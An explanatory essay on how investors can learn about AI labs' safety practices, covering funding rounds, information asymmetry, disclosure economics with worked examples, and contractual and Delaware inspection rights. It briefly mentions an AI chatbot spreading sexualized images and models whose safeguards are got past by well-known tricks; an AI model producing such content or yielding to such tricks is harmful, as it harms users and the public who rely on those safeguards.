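# What investors can find out about an AI lab's safety practice

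## What an investor would need to know, and who knows it

An AI lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are the best-known examples. A lab's safety practice is the testing, security, incident handling and release decisions it uses to find and limit serious harm from its models. The lab's staff see this work first-hand, but its investors mostly do not. Economists call this an information asymmetry, meaning that one party to a deal knows facts relevant to the deal that the other does not.

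According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, Anthropic raised about $141 billion before it listed on the stock market and had roughly $21 billion in revenue from 2023 to the middle of 2026. Investors have put more than $180 billion into OpenAI, according to Garfinkle (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI's IPO window has been pushed to 2027*. People with that much money in a company have financial reasons to care about its safety practice, whatever they think of AI's wider dangers. A bad failure can lead to lawsuits and regulatory action, drive away customers or delay a product. Buyers who cannot tell a careful lab from a careless one may also pay the same price for both, which economists call the lemons problem.

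### How labs raise money

In a private round, a lab creates new shares and sells them to buyers it has chosen, at a negotiated price. The money goes to the lab, and the contract settles what the buyers may learn afterwards. OpenAI was in the middle of such a round in early December 2026. In September it had sought $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, but it had since lowered its target to $20 billion at $1.25 trillion (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, citing the *Financial Times*). Buyers do not always pay at once. In April 2026 Google committed up to $40 billion more to Anthropic, $10 billion immediately and the rest only if Anthropic met certain milestones (Fortune, 2026). An investor that has yet to pay three quarters of the money has some leverage to keep asking questions.

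In a secondary sale, an existing holder such as an employee or an early fund sells shares to someone else. The lab gets none of the money, though it often has a contractual say over who may buy. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* recounts that the estate of FTX, a bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange, sold a stake of roughly 8% in Anthropic to institutional buyers in 2024. The estate's job was to recover money for creditors, so buyers would not have expected it to know how Anthropic tested its models and would have had to ask someone else to find out.

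A pooled vehicle collects money from many people and buys a single block of shares. Its members own part of the vehicle, and only the vehicle appears on the lab's list of shareholders. Members therefore learn what the manager learns, except what the manager has promised to keep confidential. Wealthy individuals and family offices (firms that manage one family's fortune) often invest this way. OpenAI planned to approach both groups in the autumn of 2026, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026).

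In a listing, or initial public offering (IPO), a company sells shares to the public on a stock exchange. To do so in the United States, it must file a prospectus, on a form called the S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. It may first send the SEC a confidential draft, as Anthropic did on 1 June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* described this step as starting the clock on the IPO, while Anthropic said only that the draft gave it the option to go public once the SEC had finished its review. The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October, almost five months after the SEC received the draft. The public then had 24 days to read its 335 pages before trading began on 19 November.

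### Who the investors are

Financial investors seek only a return. Venture capital firms buy into young companies and hope to sell at a profit, often after the company goes public. Kitson expected Sequoia, one of the oldest such firms, and the Japanese investment group SoftBank to be among the investors joining OpenAI's funding round. Sovereign funds invest a state's wealth. Investors from the United Arab Emirates, which invests much of its oil money through such funds, were leading the round with the US investment firm Coatue.

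Strategic investors also do business with the lab or compete with it, and most of them sell cloud computing or chips. Google supplies Anthropic with computing power and builds rival models. Anthropic projected in its filing that Google would own 13.7% and Amazon 14.7% after the listing, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026). Microsoft committed $5 billion and the chipmaker Nvidia $10 billion in late 2025, according to Fortune. The memory-chip makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix have also invested. Most holders of Anthropic's Class N shares, which generally carry no vote, are strategic investors. They have to learn about Anthropic's safety practice through their contracts and their work with the lab.

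Since 2026, anyone with a brokerage account has also been able to buy shares in Anthropic. Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* that the company set aside up to 20% of the shares in its offering for individuals. At the offer price, those shares were worth up to $16 billion. Each of these shares has one vote, but a company owned by the seven founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most stockholder matters, so public shareholders could not force Anthropic to answer a question about safety even if they all voted together.

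Axios expected most large institutions to spread their money across the big AI companies rather than pick a winner. An institution that does this has less reason to ask which lab is the most careful, and more reason to ask whether an accident at one lab could bring down the value of the others.

### Where each lab stood in December 2026

Anthropic is the simplest case because it is a listed company that does little besides AI. ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026) reports that the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each and ended its first day at $97.17 a share, worth roughly $1.75 trillion. The offering raised a record $81.3 billion. The prospectus has 94 pages of risk factors, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought the company was playing down the danger of its own technology "quite a lot".

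xAI reached the stock market earlier, inside another company. Elon Musk's rocket maker SpaceX merged with it at the start of the year, taking on the social network X as well, and then raised $75 billion in a June listing, as Ruwitch (2026), in *SpaceX blasts off with a record-breaking $75 billion IPO*, reported. ABC News nonetheless counted Anthropic as the first major AI lab to go public, which is fair enough if one thinks of SpaceX as a rocket and satellite business. Anyone who wants to own part of xAI must now buy the rockets too. The prospectus does break out the AI business as a segment, with a loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026, by the figures in Morningstar's *SpaceX's IPO filing*. Segment accounts of this kind let an investor see what the lab spends. They have no line for how it tests its models.

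Google DeepMind and Meta's AI unit belong to companies that have long been publicly traded, and investors can't buy shares in either unit on its own. Much of US securities law depends on whether a fact is material, meaning important enough that a reasonable investor would weigh it when deciding. A failed safety test might matter a lot to someone buying shares in a stand-alone lab, but it may matter little next to the earnings of Google's advertising business.

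OpenAI was still private. It announced on 8 June that it had submitted a confidential S-1 (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Confidential IPO Filing Joins Race for Largest Public Listing Ever*, 2026), so the SEC has a draft that the public cannot read. Its president, Greg Brockman, said in November that the company expected to be ready for a listing in 2027 (Kitson, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*, 2026). By December the expected date was the first half of that year.

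In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the delay to safety, telling *Fortune* that "right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public". Kitson, reporting in December, blamed sceptical markets and the pressure of Anthropic's listing. The listing cannot be the whole explanation, because Altman had ruled out going public in 2026 two months before Anthropic's shares began to trade. Outsiders cannot check Altman's explanation, and Garfinkle wondered in print whether it was easier to talk about apocalyptic fears than about present concerns. An investor deciding in December whether to join the private round had Altman's word that safety affected the timing, but no public prospectus to compare it with.

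### Three kinds of safety information

An investor might want to know about a lab's test results, incidents and internal disputes. Different people in the lab hold each kind of information, in different forms.

Test results come from the teams that examine a model before and after release. In an uplift trial, for example, the lab gives one group of novices access to the model and a second group only the internet, sets both a task related to making a dangerous pathogen, and compares how far each group gets. The evaluation team has the participants' transcripts, the graders' notes, the scores, and a record of which version of the model it used and how hard it tried to draw out the model's abilities. A shorter internal report usually goes to the executives who decide on release.

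Two published documents give outsiders a partial view of this material. A safety framework sets out which dangers the lab tests for and what it does when a model crosses a threshold. A system card, which the lab publishes with a model, describes how the lab tested that model and what it found. Lab staff write both documents and choose what to include.

A safety incident is a failure of a model or of a lab's security that caused or could have caused serious harm. xAI faced mounting scrutiny from regulators because its chatbot spread sexualized images, according to Bloomberg's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026). Users could see those images, but only the company's own files would show when staff first noticed the problem and whether anyone had tested for it. Security engineers and the teams that police misuse tend to hold the records of an incident, in the form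 of system logs, tickets and a written review of what went wrong. Lawyers often join early, and some of the analysis may then become legally privileged, so the lab can refuse to hand it over even in a lawsuit. A near miss that no user noticed may leave no trace outside the lab.

Internal disputes are disagreements among staff over whether the lab is being careful enough. In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and said publicly that AI's makers were moving quickly and irresponsibly. Garfinkle described an outpouring of concern in the days that followed, and Altman had this concern in mind when he ruled out a listing in 2026. Anthropic's shares began trading about ten weeks after the resignation, so its first public shareholders could know that one researcher had objected, but not how many colleagues agreed and stayed. Evidence of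 that is in chat messages, memos, meeting notes and sometimes board minutes, but much of it exists only in the memories of the people involved.

The people who answer investors' questions usually work in finance or law. They are seldom the ones who ran the test or raised the objection, so an honest answer can still leave out what matters. Even a completely open lab could tell an investor only what its staff know. Tests miss things, and a model may have a dangerous ability that nobody has looked for.

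### Six questions

An investor who wants to judge a lab's safety practice needs answers to six questions. The same questions apply whether the source is a contract, a prospectus, a published scorecard or an auditor's report, and few sources will contain all the answers.

1. What did the lab test? A useful answer names the dangers, the version of the model, the methods and the effort that testers put in. It also names the dangers that the lab left out.

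2. What failed? The investor needs the results that crossed a threshold or came close to it. This answer means little without the one before, since a short list of failures can come from a safe model or from a thin set of tests.

3. What did the lab release anyway? Labs do ship models with known weaknesses, sometimes for good reasons, such as a safeguard that makes the weakness hard to exploit. The investor wants to know who took the decision, on what grounds, and whether the safety framework allowed it.

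4. What went wrong in use? This covers incidents after release and also inside the lab, where staff may work with a model for weeks before any customer does. Dates matter here: when the failure happened, when staff noticed it, and when anyone outside heard.

5. Who objected? One researcher's resignation could reflect a private grievance. The same warning from the head of a testing team, in writing, a week before a release, would be a different matter, and so would the answer that management gave.

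6. Who outside has checked? The answers to the other questions nearly always start with the lab's own staff. An outside examiner adds something only to the extent that the examiner saw records and systems rather than a summary, could publish an unwelcome finding, and did not depend on the lab for the next contract.

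## Why safety that investors cannot see may go unrewarded

An investor who cannot get answers to those six questions still has to decide what to pay, and will probably rely on what it knows about AI labs in general. George Akerlof explained the problem with this in a paper about used cars.

Akerlof (1970), in *The Market for "Lemons"*, notes that an owner who has driven a car for a while has a good idea whether it is sound or a lemon (a bad car). Buyers can't tell, so sound cars and lemons sell at the same price. Owners of sound cars can't get what their cars are worth, so they may keep them. When they do, a higher proportion of the cars on offer are lemons, so buyers pay less, and more owners of sound cars drop out.

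The market can even disappear. In Akerlof's numerical example, the quality of cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality and buyers value it at 1.5 times its quality, so every car should be sold. But at a price p, only owners of cars with quality below p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which is worth only 3p/4 to a buyer, so no car sells at any price.

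Nothing like that has happened to AI labs, which have raised money on a record scale. One reason is that car buyers care about little besides the car's quality, whereas people invest in a lab mainly for its growth. A car's quality is also fixed by the time it is sold, while a lab decides each year how much to spend on safety. The part of Akerlof's paper that applies best to labs is a remark in the introduction that when buyers judge by the average of a group, most of the reward for good quality goes to the group and little to the seller who provided it. A lab that spends heavily on safety improves the reputation of labs in general, which also benefits competitors that spent nothing.

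### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show when being careful is financially worthwhile. Suppose a lab is worth $1,000 billion if it gets through the year without an accident, and an accident would cost its investors $500 billion. A careful lab has a 2% chance of an accident in the year, so its expected loss is $10 billion and it is worth $990 billion. A careless lab has a 6% chance, so it is worth $970 billion. Being careful costs the lab's current owners $15 billion.

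| What the owners have | Investors can tell the labs apart | Investors price both labs at $980 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Careful lab, after paying for care | $975 billion | $965 billion |
| Careless lab | $970 billion | $980 billion |

If investors can tell careful labs from careless ones, care leaves the owners $5 billion better off. If investors cannot, and think that half of all labs are careful, they price every lab at $980 billion, and the $15 billion a careful lab spends does not raise its price. Careful labs that notice this will stop spending, and investors will come to expect that and price every lab at $970 billion. The owners then have $970 billion instead of the $975 billion they could have had, and the chance of an accident at a lab that used to be careful has tripled. Partial visibility may not be enough either. For care to pay for itself, investors would have to price in at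 least three quarters of the $20 billion difference, which would be hard if they rely on noisy grades.

The example depends on the owners selling. Someone who keeps their shares bears the risk of an accident whether or not anyone else can see it. Suppose the owners pay for care and then sell part of the company at the common price of $980 billion. Care earns them nothing on the shares they sell, but on the shares they keep it is worth the full difference in value between the two labs. With the example's figures, care stops being profitable once the owners plan to sell more than a quarter of the company. Founders who plan to keep their shares for decades therefore have a financial reason to be careful even if investors never reward them for it. A venture fund that hopes to sell soon after a listing has much less financial reason to be careful.

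### Harm that falls on outsiders

The example so far includes only investors' losses. Suppose the same accident also does $5,000 billion of harm to people with no stake in the lab. Care cuts the chance of an accident by four percentage points, which is worth $20 billion to investors and $200 billion to outsiders. Even if investors can see the lab's safety perfectly, its owners collect only $20 billion of the $220 billion benefit, or about 9%.

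Perfectly informed investors would still choose to be careful at a cost of $15 billion. If the same reduction in risk cost $50 billion, they would turn it down, even though it would be a bargain for society.

Lawsuits could make the lab bear some of the harm, but only up to what the lab is worth. Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose only what they put in. The lab in the example is worth $500 billion after the accident. If courts took all of it, outsiders would recover a tenth of their losses, and investors would lose $1,000 billion instead of $500 billion. Care would then be worth $40 billion to investors, or 18% of the total benefit. A pension fund with shares in thousands of other companies has interests a little closer to the public's, since those companies would bear some of the $5,000 billion in losses. For most investors, though, better information would close the gap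 between $965 billion and $975 billion but would not give them a reason to count the $200 billion that care is worth to outsiders.

### What use reveals and what it does not

Economists sort goods by when buyers can judge their quality. In 1970 Phillip Nelson separated search goods, which a buyer can judge before paying, from experience goods, which a buyer can judge only afterwards. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good. *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after buying. Repairs can be credence goods. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes a customer who has paid for a repair and still worries that the work was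 unnecessary or never done.

A lab's safety practice has qualities of all these sorts. Before investing, anyone can read a safety framework and see which tests a system card lists. By using a model, customers learn how often it invents facts, ignores instructions or lets well-known tricks get past its safeguards. Users of xAI's chatbot saw the sexualized images firsthand. Failures like these are common enough to give a lab with poor safety practice a bad reputation.

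Ordinary use will not show how exposed a model is to the rarest and worst failures: whether a foreign intelligence service could steal it, whether it would give a competent criminal real help with a pathogen, or whether it would behave as well in a future crisis as it did in tests. These are credence qualities, and a clean record is weak evidence about them.

In the worked example, a careful lab has a 98% chance of getting through a year without an accident and a careless lab has a 94% chance, so an investor learns little from one accident-free year. An investor who starts with even odds that the lab is careful should be 51% confident of it after one such year and 60% confident after ten. Reaching 95% takes 71 years without an accident, which is longer than most funds would wait. An accident would not settle the question either, because careful labs also have them. An investor who saw one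 in the first year should still think there is a 25% chance that the lab was careful.

### The argument that silence gives a careless lab away

Labs could tell investors about their safety practice before an accident reveals it. Two papers from 1981 argue that sellers of good products will disclose their quality voluntarily, and that nearly all other sellers will then have to do the same, a process economists call unravelling.

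Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, gives the example of a seller with a box that could hold anything from 0 to 100 apples. The seller knows the number and may keep quiet, but may not lie. If the seller says there are at least six, a sensible buyer concludes that there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. If the seller says nothing, the buyer assumes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best to give the true number.

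The same reasoning works for labs. Suppose five labs are worth $990, $985, $980, $975 and $970 billion, with safer labs worth more. If none of them publishes its safety results, investors value each at the average, $980 billion. The two safest labs therefore gain by publishing. The other three are worth $975 billion on average, so the $980 billion lab publishes too. The average of the last two is $972.5 billion, so the $975 billion lab also publishes. Investors then know that the one lab that hasn't published is the least safe.

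*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reaches the same result with a salesman who can report or conceal each of several facts about a product but cannot misstate any. The buyer assumes that whatever the salesman leaves out is bad, so the salesman reports everything.

If this held for AI labs, the government would hardly need to make them disclose anything. Grossman distinguishes laws that punish lying from laws that force sellers to disclose, and in the apple seller's market the ban on lying is enough. An investor could treat each gap in a lab's system card as a failed test, and the lab would hurry to fill it.

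### Why labs can stay silent anyway

Grossman's result covers claims that outsiders can easily check. If a doctor names a medical school and a class rank, a patient can look them up. But a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer specialist in the world doesn't help the patient, because nobody has defined "best". A proper account of the doctor's skill wouldn't help either, because the patient would need four years of medical school to understand it.

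Much of the evidence about a lab's safety is hard for investors to judge, just as a doctor's skill is hard for patients to judge. If a lab states that its safeguards held up against expert attackers, the value of that statement depends on who the experts were, how long they had and what the lab counted as a successful attack. An outside auditor could check some of this, but most investors could not, and a careless lab can make the same statement just as easily.

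Milgrom's result also requires that the buyer can check the claim "I have reported everything I know". Nobody reading a system card can check that. Milgrom also found that when a buyer can take in only some of the facts, the seller reports the most favourable ones. A lab that ran forty tests for readers who can absorb only ten results would show them the best ten. An alert reader could infer that the other thirty were no better than the worst of those ten, but some of them could still be very bad.

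Disclosure can also hurt a lab. Detailed test results may show competitors what a model can do, show attackers which safeguards are weak and be quoted in lawsuits after an accident. Robert Verrecchia added a cost of disclosure to the theory in 1983. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Richardson, 2001) summarises the result: the higher the cost, the better the news must be before a firm will release it.

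If there were many labs instead of five, with values spread evenly between $970 billion and $990 billion, and disclosure cost each of them $5 billion, those worth less than $980 billion would stay silent. Investors would price the silent labs at $975 billion, their average value. A lab worth $980 billion would gain nothing by disclosing, because it would have the same $975 billion left after paying to disclose. Half the labs would therefore stay silent, and investors could not treat silence as proof that a lab is the worst. If disclosure cost $10 billion, all of them would stay silent. Richarson also reports Verrecchia's later finding that the pressure to disclose grows as the information becomes more precise, because withholding precise information hurts a firm more. Many safety tests are still imprecise, which makes it easier for a lab to withhold their results.

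The objection that fits AI labs best comes from *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985), which examines why managers withhold facts whose release would move the share price without changing the firm's future earnings. One answer is that investors may doubt whether the manager has the information at all. A lab may never have run the test, whereas a seller of apples has obviously seen the apples. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, list this and Verrecchia's model as the two standard reasons why unravelling stops short.

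In a hypothetical group of 100 labs, half have run a particular test, which a lab is equally likely to pass or fail. A lab that passes is worth $990 billion, and one that fails is worth $970 billion. The 25 that pass publish the result. The other 75 stay silent, of which 25 failed and 50 never ran the test. Investors cannot tell which are which, so they value each silent lab at the average, about $977 billion. That is nearly $7 billion more than a failed lab would be worth if investors knew its result. A failed lab gains less from silence when the test is more common. If 90 of the labs had run it, investors would value a silent lab at only about $972 billion.

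In this kind of model, a manager learns bad news by chance. A lab has more control because it picks its own tests. It can test in private and publish only if it passes, or skip the test if a written record of failure would be awkward. Forcing labs to publish every result would stop them from hiding failures but make skipping tests more tempting. Investors therefore need to know which tests a lab skipped, and a lab that considered a danger and decided not to test for it should at least be able to say why.

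### The case against the lemons account

A few well-known labs dominate the field and keep returning to the same investors for money, unlike a stranger selling a single used car. They have ways to show investors that they are careful, and some reason to do so.

One way for a careful lab to show investors that it is careful is to do something a careless lab would find too expensive. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) uses job applicants to show when such a signal works. Suppose half the applicants produce 1 unit of value for an employer and half produce 2, and employers can't tell which are which. A unit of education costs a less able applicant 1 and an able one 0.5, and it doesn't change what either produces. Employers pay 2 to people with at least 1.5 units of education and 1 to everyone else. The less able would have to spend 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't get the education. The able spend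 0.75 to gain 1, so they do, and employers can then tell the two groups apart.

The signal works only because it costs the better applicants less. It can also leave everyone worse off. Without any education, everyone in the example would earn the average of 1.5. With it, the less able earn 1 and the more able have 1.25 left after paying for their studies.

By this test, a web page of safety principles is no evidence for an investor, because any lab can publish one. Complete test results published with their methods are much better evidence, because a careless lab has more to lose by publishing them. Delays are harder to interpret. Holding back a finished model costs any lab sales, but a lab that wants the time for testing gets something in return, so a long and expensive delay does suggest that it cares about safety. A delay that costs little is very weak evidence. For example, Altman gave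 safety as the reason for delaying OpenAI's listing, but sceptical markets may already have made waiting attractive, so a lab with no interest in safety could have made the same choice.

Warranties are another option. Grossman points out that a buyer who cannot check how well a car is built can easily check whether it breaks down, so a promise to pay for breakdowns can replace a promise about quality. A lab can make such promises to its customers, but not usefully to its shareholders, who own the company that would be paying. Founders could offer shareholders something similar by agreeing to hold their own shares for many years, so that they would share the losses from an accident. No private warranty could cover the $5,000 billion of harm to outsiders.

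Reputation is probably the strongest part of the case. Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, note that economists have long seen reputations and brand names as private ways to make firms keep their promises when no outside party enforces them. Akerlof observed that a brand name gives disappointed customers a way to punish the seller. Spence's job applicants enter the market too seldom to build a reputation, but labs sell often enough to do so. A bank that builds its systems on a lab's model will run its own tests, pay for years and leave if the model embarrasses it. Its departure would show up in the lab's revenue. Investors may therefore not need to see safety themselves if customers can see it and pay for it.

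That seems right for the failures customers notice. A bank will pay more for a model that does not leak its data. But the bank gains no more than anybody else from a model that refuses to help a stranger make a pathogen, and it has little chance of finding out whether someone could get around the refusal. A lab under pressure to save money might therefore cut its work on preventing catastrophes before its data security, though careful habits in one may carry over to the other.

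Investors can also profit from investigating a lab's safety themselves. If a fund correctly identifies the $990 billion lab while the market prices it at $980 billion, buying a 1% stake would gain it $100 million in expectation, enough to pay for a great deal of investigation. Other investors might then follow the fund. Akerlof describes how people starting new ventures in India would approach an established managing agency, a firm that ran businesses on behalf of their owners, because its good name encouraged others to invest. A famous venture fund's backing can encourage investment in a lab in much the same way. This helps later investors only if the fund looked into the lab's safety before investing, and they can't easily check whether it did.

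### When the lab does not know either

All of this assumes that the lab knows how safe it is, but it may not. The science of testing AI models is young, and a lab's staff may not know whether the chance of a serious accident this year is 2% or 6%. In that case, neither the lab nor its investors know how large the risk is, which has different effects from an information asymmetry.

There is no lemons problem if a lab knows no more about its own safety than investors do. Akerlof notes that if buyers and sellers have the same estimates of quality, the cars sell even when the estimates are uncertain. The owner of a sound car doesn't know it is sound, so has no reason to hold it back. Unravelling cannot occur either, because a lab cannot reveal a number that it does not have. Investors could read all of the labs' files and still pay $980 billion for each lab.

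Care can still go unrewarded. Suppose the lab thinks its $15 billion safety programme has a 50% chance of cutting the risk from 6% to 2% and a 50% chance of achieving nothing. The expected gain to investors is $10 billion, which is less than the programme costs, so they will not pay for it, even though the expected gain including outsiders is $110 billion. More disclosure would not change their minds, but better ways to measure safety might, because the lab could then find out which programmes worked and stop paying for the others.

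An investor will often struggle to tell whether a lab doesn't know the answer to a question or is withholding it, and a lab that would rather not answer has an obvious reason to plead ignorance. Labs are seldom completely ignorant, though. A lab may not know its true chance of an accident, but it does know how many people worked on the tests, how long they had, which results worried them and who asked for more time. Investors usually know none of this, and the lab could tell them without any new science.

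## Reading and negotiating information rights in a private lab

A private lab has no general duty to tell its investors how long a safety test lasted or who asked for more time. Investors who want this information have to negotiate for it, ideally before they invest.

In the United States, negotiations usually start from NVCA's *Investors’ Rights Agreement*, a model contract from the National Venture Capital Association, a trade body, which last revised it in October 2025. Lawyers fill in the blanks and keep or strike the options in square brackets. Some companies file their agreements with the SEC when they list, as the aircraft maker BETA Technologies did with its *Amended and Restated Investors’ Rights Agreement* (2025). AI labs have published few of theirs, so readers usually have to infer a particular lab's terms from the model text, though its investors may have negotiated better or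 worse ones.

### What the standard contract provides

Most of the rights belong to "Major Investors", those that, together with their affiliates, hold at least an agreed number of shares. The drafters advise setting the number "high enough to avoid burdensome disclosure requirements" but low enough to include investors who really need information. If OpenAI set the threshold at just 0.1% and sold shares at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, an investor would need $1.25 billion of stock to qualify. The model's information clauses give investors below the threshold only the right to ask, once a quarter, for a count of the company's shares and options.

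A major investor receives annual financial statements within 180 days of the end of the year and quarterly ones within 45 days. It also receives the annual budget and business plan once the board has approved them. None of these documents has to mention safety. An investor could ask for a budget line showing the staff and computing power the lab plans to use for safety testing, and for the actual figures at the end of the year. The lab could supply both easily, and an optional clause already requires it to explain material differences between its budget and its results. The investor could then see whether the safety programme had been cut, but not whether it worked.

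The inspection clause looks more promising because it lets a major investor visit the company's premises, examine its "books of account and records" and question its officers. The investor must pay for the inspection, and its purpose must be to monitor the investment. Records could include test reports and incident reviews. But the company need not "create any new information or materials", so an investor cannot demand a report on a test that nobody wrote up. The company may also withhold anything it honestly and reasonably considers "a trade secret or confidential information", or anything whose disclosure would weaken its legal privilege.

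Almost every unpublished fact about a lab's safety is confidential. Read literally, the exclusion for confidential information therefore lets investors inspect only what the lab would be willing to publish. An investor who can change only a few words of the contract should try to strike out "or confidential information". The contract would still protect the lab's trade secrets, and another part of it already requires the investor to keep what it learns confidential.

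Some investors also negotiate the right to send an observer to board meetings. The observer has no vote but receives the same papers as the directors. The company can exclude the observer to protect legal privilege, trade secrets or "highly confidential information", to avoid competitive harm, or because of a conflict of interest. Because the confidentiality exception covers only "highly" confidential information, an observer may hear things that the company could refuse to show under the inspection clause. An observer also doesn't have to know what to ask for, but hears only what management brings to the board.

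Under the confidentiality clause, investors may use what they learn only to monitor their investment or make decisions about it. They may share it with their own partners, with a prospective buyer of their shares who accepts the same restrictions, and with lawyers, accountants and consultants. Access to consultants matters because few funds employ anyone who can judge an uplift trial. Investors may also disclose information when the law requires it, but not just because they think the public ought to know.

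Foreign investors may get less information, because an optional clause lets them see the accounts but not "material non-public technical information", a term from the law under which the US government reviews foreign investments for security risks. Singapore's sovereign fund, GIC (2026), co-led Anthropic's funding round in May 2026, and investors from the United Arab Emirates were leading OpenAI's round in December. If their contracts include the clause, two of the largest sources of money for AI labs may be unable to see a detailed test of a model's dangers. The drafters admit that the term is unclear and suggest that it may be simpler to limit foreign investors to financial information.

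All these rights end when the company lists. The company can stop sending accounts earlier, from 30 to 60 days before it expects to file its registration statement, if it reasonably concludes that SEC rules require it. Anthropic filed its public prospectus on 26 October 2026. Under the model's terms, its major investors could have stopped receiving accounts as early as 27 August, but could have kept asking to inspect records until the listing.

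The company and the holders of a majority of the major investors' shares can also agree to cancel the financial-statement and inspection rights of every major investor, including one that objected. They cannot cancel a provision that names a particular investor unless that investor consents. A fund that negotiates any promise about safety is therefore better protected if the clause names the fund.

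### Investors who also back a rival

The model agreement lets a company withhold information from competitors, but a financial firm does not count as a competitor if it owns less than 20% of every rival and has no right to appoint a director at any of them. Another clause expressly allows investment funds to invest in competing companies, provided they keep each company's secrets. Under these terms, a venture fund could hold shares in both OpenAI and Anthropic and keep its information rights in each. Google, which builds rival AI models, would count as Anthropic's competitor unless the contract named it as an exception.

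OpenAI appears to have been stricter. During its October 2024 funding round, people with knowledge of the talks told reporters that it expected investors not to fund its rivals, according to an article that OODA Loop carried. Elon Musk, who was already suing OpenAI, asked a court to forbid any such arrangement. *Sam Altman Calls Musk's Claim Of Ban On Rivals 'False'* (Foretek, 2025) reported on 6 February 2025 that Altman had denied the claim in a sworn declaration.

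Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the declaration a month later in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). Altman denied telling anyone in the round that they could invest only if they stayed away from competitors. But he said OpenAI had told certain investors with continuing access to its confidential information that it would have to end that access if they made "non-passive investments in OpenAI's competitors". He called the restriction a necessary protection against misuse and said he understood it to be industry standard. The judge refused the injunction, noting that Musk's company xAI had not produced a declaration from any investor, and took no position on the underlying facts.

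The quoted passage does not define "non-passive". A fund that took a seat on a rival's board would lose its access under either version. A fund that bought 5% of a rival and regularly advised its management would keep its rights under the model, but might well lose them at OpenAI. Musk's lawsuit did not settle the point. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* describes the claims as breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and reports that the judge dismissed them after an advisory jury found in May 2026 that they were filed too late.

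Many investors could face this choice. WIRED's *OpenAI and Anthropic May Be Rivals, but Investors Aren’t Picking Sides* (2026) counted about 90 firms that had invested in both labs, or roughly 42% of OpenAI's investors. Bloomberg Law's *VCs Break Taboo by Backing Both Anthropic, OpenAI in AI Battle* (2026) noted that venture investors once frowned on the practice. Sound Ventures, which backed both labs early on, asked their chief executives for permission first, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

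Investing in two labs protects a fund if one of them falls behind. But if the fund gives up confidential information in order to invest in both, it loses a useful chance to compare their safety practices.

### Other routes to information

The purchase agreement for the shares contains warranties, which are statements of fact about the company, typically on matters such as lawsuits, compliance with the law and ownership of its technology. The company lists any exceptions in a disclosure schedule. If a warranty is false and the schedule does not mention the problem, the buyer may be able to claim damages, so the company's lawyers have a reason to list every problem.

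An investor could ask a lab to warrant that, apart from any incidents it lists, no model has crossed a danger threshold in its safety framework and nobody has stolen a model. If either had happened, the lab would have to disclose it, refuse the warranty or risk a claim. An investor could learn something even from a refusal. A warranty describes the company on only one day, but investors who pay in stages can ask the lab to repeat its warranties before each payment. Google agreed to pay Anthropic in stages and could have asked for this, but whether it did is not public.

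A fund may also obtain a separate letter. NVCA's *Management Rights Letter* (2020) gives an investor without a board seat the right to advise management on "significant business issues", receive board papers and raise concerns with the board. Like the main agreement, it lets the company withhold highly confidential material, and it ends when the company goes public.

The management rights letter exists because of US pension law. A venture fund that takes pension money can avoid some onerous duties if at least half its assets are in companies where it has management rights. A fund therefore has a reason to want the letter that is unrelated to any suspicion of the lab, which should make the letter easier to request. The letter does not limit the "significant business issues" to commercial ones, so an investor could ask about safety in its meetings with management.

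Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets stockholders inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, such as investigating possible wrongdoing. It applies to Anthropic and OpenAI's main company, which are both incorporated there. Before March 2025, stockholders sometimes obtained executives' emails this way. The state then narrowed the right to a list of mainly formal records, including board minutes, papers that directors received, and three years of annual financial statements. A stockholder must now describe the purpose and the records sought "with reasonable particularity". To get anything beyond the list, the stockholder must also show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that the specific records are essential.

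Board papers could still be revealing. If a lab's directors discussed a worrying test before approving a release, the minutes might show what they knew. Investors normally couldn't see a report that stayed within the testing team.

Investors in private companies often cannot use even this narrower right. Under the model agreement, each investor waives its section 220 rights "unconditionally and irrevocably" until the company lists. The drafters reason that major investors have contractual rights instead, and that smaller ones need only know what share of the company they own. After the listing, the contractual rights end and the statutory right returns. If Anthropic's early backers signed this text, then after November 2026 they could no longer demand a visit to the lab, but they could ask for its board minutes, as could someone who had bought shares on the stock exchange.

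Anthropic and OpenAI's main company are also public benefit corporations. PitchBook (2026) notes that Anthropic is legally required to balance its mission against shareholders' returns. Delaware law requires such a company to give its stockholders a statement, at least once every two years, on the public benefit it exists to promote. The statement must include the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, factual information based on those standards, and an assessment of how well the company has done.

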